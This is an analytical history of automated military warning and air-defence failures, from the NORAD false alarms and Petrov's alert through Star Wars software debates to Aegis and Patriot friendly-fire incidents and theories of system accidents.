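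Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that an attack would produce, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different attacks. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) says the alert lasted just over three minutes, though the officers took about half an hour to end the whole episode. The Pentagon's duty officer called a formal conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the rules for such conferences, the Pacific Command's flying command post prepared to take off, and it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

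NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed in the machine that assembled these messages and replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that a count of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. Borning points out that the messages carried none of the standard checks for errors. One such check adds a binary digit to each character so that the number of 1s is always even. Changing a 0 to a 2 would have made the number of 1s odd and exposed the error, if the computer had added the extra digit before the message reached the faulty chip.

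NORAD's officers also could not see what their own system was sending to the other command posts. Afterwards they got a display that showed it, and engineers took the missile counts out of the test messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on June 6 the false attack appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events at NORAD were continuing.

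One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball places it on June 3, 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call much better.

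### Stanislav Petrov's alarm, September 26, 1983

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 began with a satellite error, whereas in both American cases the sensors had worked correctly and the fault occurred later in the warning system. Shortly after midnight, a warning centre south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes the computer reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

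Petrov decided in about five minutes that the warning was false. In later interviews, he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence, because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. He had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and he later said that he had been far from certain.

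The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines. No public record shows that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert that night. But the computers had already passed the warning to the general staff automatically, so it is unclear what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. Popular accounts in which he alone prevented a nuclear war assume that his superiors would have believed him and launched.

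Petrov reasoned well but was partly lucky. If sunlight had produced 200 false launches, he could not have cited the small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm. A real American attack that began with a few missiles, perhaps to destroy command centres, would also have looked to him like a false alarm.

### What the number of alarms does and does not show

When NORAD's system picked up something unusual, officers held conferences at up to three levels. A missile display conference let duty officers evaluate the data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted them for 18 months:

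| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, dealt with real events that satellites or radars had picked up, or with changes to the sensors. Their number rose sharply in 1980, but Marsh attributes the apparent growth in alarms to more sensitive equipment, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. In Marsh's view, researchers who used the conference figures in models of accidental war were counting ordinary surveillance as false alarms.

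The 147 conferences on possible threats, roughly two a week, are more relevant, but duty officers resolved nearly all of them without involving anyone more senior. The four threat assessments had different causes. On October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at 4 a.m., and he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one briefly seemed to threaten North America. The other two assessments followed the alarms of November 9 and June 3.

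These figures show that officers could sort out a steady flow of ambiguous data in peacetime. They are of little use for estimating the chance of an accidental war, because four threat assessments are far too few to establish how often one would escalate, and none took place during a severe crisis. The count of computer failures is also incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen thought equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

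A crisis matters so much because it changes the base rate, which is the chance of an attack that officers assume before any alarm. Suppose that a convincing false alarm occurs twice a year, that the system would certainly detect a real attack, and that in quiet times officers put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand per year. An alarm is then 2,000 times more likely to be false than real. Now suppose that during a crisis they put the chance of an attack in the coming week at one in five. The chance of a false alarm in that week is still only about one in 26, so the same alarm is about five times more likely to be real than false. Officers who would have dismissed it in a quiet year now have good reason to believe it, even though the warning system has not changed.

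Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the error, and wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Repeated false alarms can also make people doubt a real one. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alarm could have escalated much further if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

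### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate once it has certainly happened. By the 1980s, missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their underground silos. Borning gives typical errors of 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II and 280 metres for a newer Minuteman III. A country might therefore lose its land-based missiles if it did not launch them before the enemy's warheads arrived.

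Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, proposed a limited version of launch on warning for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles and arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that random signals were extremely unlikely to match the code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading because it left out other ways the plan could go wrong. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and could not know that they were unarmed. The plan also gave up radar confirmation. Petrov's alarm, which Borning did not know about, came from infrared satellites like those Garwin wanted to rely on, though one reflection would be less likely to fool several satellites at different angles.

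Borning argues against launch on warning because even a rare computer failure could be so disastrous that a warning system must be more reliable than any other computer system. Engineers can use reliable parts and add backups, but backups make a system more complicated and can introduce new faults. The first space shuttle launch was delayed because a software repair had created a 1 in 67 chance that the shuttle's four main computers and their backup would start out of step.

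Engineers also cannot list every situation a system will encounter. On October 5, 1960, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. The program met that specification, so a mathematical proof that it did would not have prevented the false warning.

People usually discover such gaps by using a system for years under real conditions. A warning system has to work during a nuclear crisis with both sides on high alert, which nobody can responsibly stage as a test. Governments would probably switch to launch on warning only during a crisis, when they would be relying on the system in conditions where they had never tried it. Alerts on one side could also trigger alerts on the other. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received reports of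 unknown jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on an exercise.

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people had a few minutes to find the mistake before they had to do anything irreversible. Launch on warning takes away that time. Wiener had the same worry about fast machines in general. Marsh, a Navy officer considerably more confident in the warning system than Borning, also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a policy that required stronger evidence of an attack.

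Supporters of launch on warning could answer that an enemy who expects the United States to ride out an attack may be more tempted to launch one. General Ellis of SAC told Congress that the country had to keep the option because the enemy could never be sure it would not be used. Borning does not estimate how much giving it up would weaken deterrence, so his argument cannot show that doing so would make war less likely overall. But submarines at sea could survive a first strike and retaliate later, which greatly weakens the case for launching quickly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposed as a long-term goal that the United States wait 24 hours before retaliating. That would require communications able to survive the attack, which many experts doubted the country had. Blair also testified that American forces were in practice set up to launch on warning, whatever the declared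 policy.

### David Parnas's case against the Star Wars software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons on the ground and in space. The system would have had to attack missiles within about 90 seconds of detecting their launch, which left almost no role for people, so today it would be called an autonomous weapon. The programme's director suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, which Borning considered the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

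David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, resigned from the programme's computing panel in June 1985. He published the essays he had sent with his resignation as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He did not object to weapons research in general, but he thought that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this system.

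Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most physical structures, a small change in the load causes a small change in the result, so an engineer who has tested a beam at 10 tons and at 20 can predict what it will do at 15. Software lacks this continuity. A program may handle 10 missiles and 20 missiles correctly and fail at 16, because that number happens to make it run a line containing a mistake. Engineers cannot try every case, since a program with only 300 yes-or-no settings has about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Computer chips have many states too, but they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, and engineers can test one of those thoroughly.

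This point applies equally to the software in airliners and telephone exchanges, which has earned trust through long use. The argument therefore depends on what Parnas said about SDI in particular.

The requirements for SDI depended on what the Soviet Union did. Programmers had to make assumptions about how warheads and decoys would look and move so that the software could tell them apart, but the Soviet Union could change both their appearance and their movement, even on the day of the attack. It could also destroy or jam parts of the network, so nobody could predict which computers would still work or how many targets each would have to handle. Programmers usually make sure a system meets its deadlines by planning for the heaviest possible load, but SDI's programmers could not know what that load would be.

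Nobody could test the whole SDI system realistically before its first use. Parnas explained that military software becomes reliable through testing and repeated fixes in the field. Even small changes to an aircraft's program go through ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still turn up in combat. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A war fought by SDI would be over before anyone could fix its software.

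Parnas did not expect new methods to solve this. Artificial intelligence at the time often meant copying human experts' rules of thumb, but no expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for an operating system core of several thousand lines. His other objection to proofs still holds, because a proof does not help if the specification is based on a wrong guess about the enemy.

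### The replies of John McCarthy and the computing panel

McCarthy, who had criticised Weizenbaum's book nine years earlier, thought that SDI's critics were using computer science to support a political position. In a letter of July 31, 1985, he compared the estimated 6 to 10 million lines of SDI software with the 50 million lines that ran AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges (McCarthy, 1985). The telephone network also had 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and had worked well from the start. He added that many programs deal with emergencies too dangerous to stage, that computers could check proofs of parts of a program, and that engineers could simulate battles more demanding than a real one.

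The telephone example is a good answer to the claim that SDI's software was simply too large to write. It is a much weaker answer to Parnas, who listed size as only one of several difficulties. Telephone engineers know what a call is, can measure ordinary traffic and can repair an exchange while the rest of the network keeps running, and callers do not change their calls to defeat the exchange. Even so, in January 1990 a mistake in a software update caused failures to spread from exchange to exchange, blocking about half of AT&T's long-distance calls for nine hours. AT&T's engineers then found and fixed the mistake, which SDI's engineers could not have done in the middle of an attack.

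McCarthy's point about simulation is stronger, because a simulated battle can include more missiles, more jamming and more broken equipment than a real one. It would find many faults that depend on heavy loads. But Borning had a good reply, that designers test for the circumstances they expect. A simulator would leave out anything its writers had overlooked, such as radar echoes from the moon.

McCarthy (1985) argued in *Statement on SDI*, an unfinished draft from December 1985, that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than faulty hardware. He proposed a survey of how often software had caused failures, delays and extra costs in earlier large projects, and admitted that his impressions came from newspapers. The survey was a sensible idea, and neither side had done one. It would have shown how well engineers build software that they can rehearse with and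 correct, but Parnas's doubts were not quite about software of that kind.

The Eastport Study Group, the programme's computing panel chaired by Danny Cohen, took Parnas's concerns more seriously. It called software the paramount problem of SDI and recommended loosely connected battle stations instead of one tightly coordinated system. Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, also describes the panel's plans for testing. Engineers would begin with a simulation of the whole defence and replace its simulated parts with real ones as these became available, to discover mismatches early.

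Cohen also rejected the standard of perfection. He thought any progress towards a missile defence would be a major accomplishment, while Parnas took literally Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Much of the dispute came from this difference. A defence that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would let 1,000 through, enough to destroy the country it was protecting, but it might still discourage an attack by making the result uncertain. Parnas's argument is very strong against Reagan's promise, but against the more modest aim it shows only that nobody would know beforehand whether the defence would stop 90% of the warheads or hardly any.

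Separate stations would make that less of a problem if they failed independently. Suppose warheads have to pass three layers of defence and each layer misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, 0.8% of the warheads get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 80 out of 10,000. If all three layers miss the same warheads, because they share a programming error or the same decoys fool them, 2,000 get through. Engineers can't tell which result to expect by testing one station against one practice missile. Borning added that even stations that exchanged little data would affect one another, since debris from one station's targets could confuse another's sensors.

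The panel therefore partly answered the problem of testing, and McCarthy answered the problem of size well, but neither had much of an answer to an enemy who could choose the conditions of the first real battle. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without deploying the defence that Reagan had described.

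## Failures of automated air defence since 1988

Unlike Star Wars (SDI), some smaller defences did go into service, and they have had the real attacks to learn from and the time afterwards to find faults that Parnas thought SDI would lack. Two American examples are the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot. Each combines a radar, computers that track whatever the radar detects, and guided missiles. Kahn and colleagues found the two systems' operating modes very similar. Either system can leave identification to its operators, identify targets by preset rules and recommend an attack, or fire by itself unless an operator stops it.

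Both rely heavily on IFF (identification, friend or foe). The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. A missing reply is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because the device may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had turned the firing key himself, so Aegis was serving as a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

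In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Navy investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered and reported.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
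| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The investigators found a likely cause for the false IFF reading. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his IFF console kept accepting replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. He had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He announced an F-14, and a colleague labelled the aircraft as one on the large screens. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the F-14 label stayed on the screens.

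The reported descent is harder to explain. The altitudes that Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The investigators also thought he might have misread range as altitude. Several of the crew remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

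The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. The old number was reassigned to an American jet far to the southeast. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told, correctly for the jet, that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over 4474. Their timeline gives the newer theory some support, since an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected the distant jet when its speed was 448 knots. But the theory does not explain the coordinator's repeated warnings, because he remembered that the number had changed.

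Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The tapes confirm only that it was climbing. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was, and an operator had classified this one as "unknown, assumed enemy" under standing guidance for flights from Iran. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis had recorded data that should have cast doubt on the F-14 label, and the investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. However, an attacker could also have climbed and sent a Mode III reply.

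The standing guidance took little account of base rates. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region, and the last confirmed attack on a ship by Iranian jets had been in February. But Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the gunboat battle gave Rogers a reason to expect aircraft to join in. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

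In Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Pentagon sources blamed sailors who had misread the radar data under pressure. That is partly fair, but the equipment made the mistakes easier to make. The four large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so he and his officers had to look at a small readout or trust what they heard. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF console follow the selected aircraft automatically.

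Their superiors disagreed about how much the false descent had mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, because Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Both accepted that the crew had not been culpable. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight, though the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the battle.

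David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, which was within 20 miles of the Vincennes, had meanwhile concluded that the aircraft was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not tell Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its more advanced Aegis radar.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. It had been running for more than 100 hours, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced its failure to an error in how its computer calculated time.

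When a Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only signals from a limited area around that position, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a Scud.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of one tenth never end, like those of one third in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers could in effect store only multiples of 1/8,388,608. One tenth is 838,860.8 of these, and the computer dropped the 0.8.

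error per tick = 0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the error moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
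| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the final shift is several times the 137 metres at which the target left the gate.

A slow clock should not have caused this by itself, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, and an error that affects both almost cancels out. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not to every part that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time with one error from a time with a different error, and the errors no longer cancelled out.

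The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, and each move would have restarted the system's clock. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft, which was a simple distribution shift. On February 11, two weeks before the failure, Israeli data showed the Army that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. A Patriot lost its target at a shift of 50%, which it would reach after about 20 hours, but the officials responsible did not calculate this. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long.

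The officials released corrected software on February 16. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to attach them, fearing that a recorder might shut the system down.

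### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, or two of eleven.

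The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. According to the British military's inquiry, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radar missile because of how it was descending. The rules for recognising such missiles covered models from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's IFF device had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the other IFF modes. The battery also had no link to the wider air-defence network. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

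A person approved that attack, but the Patriot system fired on the F/A-18 without an order to fire. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). On April 2, operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

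The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot a substantial success in the war but found three main weaknesses. First, IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. The panel called this "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Second, batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Third, the Army had designed Patriot's procedures, displays and training for heavy missile attacks, in which operators would have to trust the software.

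There was no heavy missile attack in 2003, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the panel estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile once in a million times would do so three times. Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles, even an excellent classifier could be dangerous.

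Patriot crews were also badly prepared to catch the computer's mistakes. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic. They also needed a way to talk directly to pilots. Their screens were of limited help because, according to MIT Technology Review, they showed the computer's conclusions as icons.

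SpaceNews reported the panel's view that operators should play a greater part in choosing targets. This is sensible for aircraft, but a ballistic missile may leave too little time. A compromise that lets the system fire automatically at missiles but requires approval for aircraft works only if a person can check the classification against something else, such as a flight plan or another radar. Without that check, it would not have protected White or the Tornado's crew, because the system had classified both aircraft as missiles.

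The case of the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, weakens the argument for simply giving people more control. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which trained Patriot crews to trust the system, with the Navy, which trained Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. Both services shot down aircraft by mistake. More time and better displays would have helped in both cases, but telling crews to trust the system less would have helped only with Patriot, and telling them to trust it more would have helped only on the Vincennes.

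### The South African gun, 2007

On October 12, 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. People often cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon going out of control, a view the first newspaper reports encouraged. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun swinging wildly and emptying both its 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it.

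Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, gave parliament a very different account. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), he said that technicians had just repaired the gun, which stood in a line of eight, 20 metres apart, and that it fired for an eighth of a second. The twin barrels together normally fire about 1,100 shells a minute, so the gun would have fired two or three shells in that time. Emptying both magazines would have taken nearly half a minute, so the two accounts cannot both be right.

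The army at first looked into a possible software fault, ITWeb reported. While the inquiry was under way, the soldiers' union asked the army to withdraw all similar guns until independent experts had certified them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). In January 2008 the army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) places the failure at the connection between the mechanism that turns the gun and a lever for switching between hand and motor operation. The police also found no software fault or negligence, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

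The official finding comes partly from the army that owned the gun, but no public evidence contradicts it, and nobody has shown that the gun's computer selected a target. The accident is a good reason to fit guns with physical stops that prevent them from turning towards their own side, but it is poor evidence about machines that identify targets.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the first aircraft ejected and survived. Their jet had been serving as an aerial tanker for the carrier Harry S. Truman, which Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking with drones and missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the airmen first thought the cruiser's missile was chasing a Houthi weapon.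 The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken their jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, much as the Patriot crews had mistaken aircraft for missiles in 2003.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year after USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders saw the danger too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account in which the cruiser's identification systems broke down about 11 times a day. The ship had spent only seven of 45 days operating with the rest of its group.

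The Navy, quoted by Janes, also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough. The investigators judged the captain much more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had better reason than Rogers to expect friendly aircraft nearby, because their carrier was part of the same group. But in both cases, a crew under attack settled on a wrong identification, and the people who doubted it, or could have corrected it, did not get through in time.

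### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. A system can have one property without the other, as with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture can wait, or an assembly line, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple because a breakdown is easy to see.

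Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each adds new interactions. He also thought such systems were hard to manage, because their complexity requires giving operators freedom to investigate surprises, while their tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

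The Vincennes shootdown fits Perrow's description of a system accident well. An IFF console that had to be adjusted by hand, unusual atmospheric conditions and a military aircraft on the ground were each harmless alone. Together they led the crew to mistake an airliner for an F-14 while it came five or six miles closer every minute. Air defence will always be tightly coupled, because the speed of the attacker's weapon limits the time to respond. The Dhahran failure fits poorly, since the Army had known of the fault for two weeks and could have avoided it by restarting the system. Perrow distinguished system accidents from simpler failures of one component, and South Africa's army described the Lohatla gun's failure as the simpler kind.

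Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Jets land on a carrier's flight deck within metres of fuel, weapons and people, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing. The researchers credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks and letting whoever knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. By this account, the Gettysburg went wrong because it had barely trained with its group and its crew did not challenge the captain effectively.

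Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He intended this as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had enormous budgets and strict discipline, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. He still found many dangerous incidents, including the false warnings described earlier and some caused by safety measures. For example, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could check whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the accident would have produced the same signs as an attack.

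Sagan also found that organisations often learned little from near misses, because officers had reasons to hide them or blame individuals. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never promised perfect safety and that Sagan had overstated its optimism.

A near miss can support Perrow's theory if one stresses how close it came to an accident, or the Berkeley group's if one stresses that people caught it. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a navy can't use it to estimate whether it will make one wrongful attack in five years or in fifty. The theory is more useful as a warning against adding another automatic check without asking how that check could fail.

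Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories concentrate on the people who operate a system, when the important mistakes may have occurred years earlier, as the armed forces bought and wrote its software. The armed forces often leave this work to contractors and give the software's future users little say. One of Ding's examples is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017 after its crew lost track of which touch-screen station controlled the steering. Ten sailors died. The Navy later began replacing touch-screen throttles with physical ones, which sailors preferred.

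Ding's argument explains parts of the Vincennes and Patriot cases that a study of the operators alone would miss. The 1988 investigators noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for use on the open ocean, where few airliners fly close to warships. An experienced crew that had tried the IFF console near a busy airport might have noticed that it did not follow the selected aircraft. Israeli users of the Patriot found its clock fault two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, but the corrected software reached the American battery there the day after the attack.

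It is harder to show that buying software differently would have prevented the deaths. The armed forces bought most of their successful software in the same way, so a list of accidents cannot show how much the method raised the risk. A fair test would compare similar systems whose users had different amounts of influence on the design. Procurement also does not fully explain the Gettysburg case, because the crew had too little practice with the group it was protecting. Ding's argument is strongest as an addition to the other two, because Ding identifies mistakes that a navy can correct before a crew has to make a decision in four minutes.

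### The attacks that these systems stopped

A count of wrongful attacks does not show what would have happened without air defences. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, the crew did not fire at the missiles, and 37 sailors died. Rogers knew this history when he fired fourteen months later. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, when the crew had only seconds left.

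Even when the number of interceptions is known, the number of lives they saved is uncertain. Iraq fired about 88 Scuds in 1991. The one that hit the barracks at Dhahran caused most of the direct deaths, and most of the others killed nobody. The nine missiles that Patriot stopped in 2003 might therefore have killed very few people or, if one had hit a crowded headquarters, far more than the three airmen Patriot killed by mistake.

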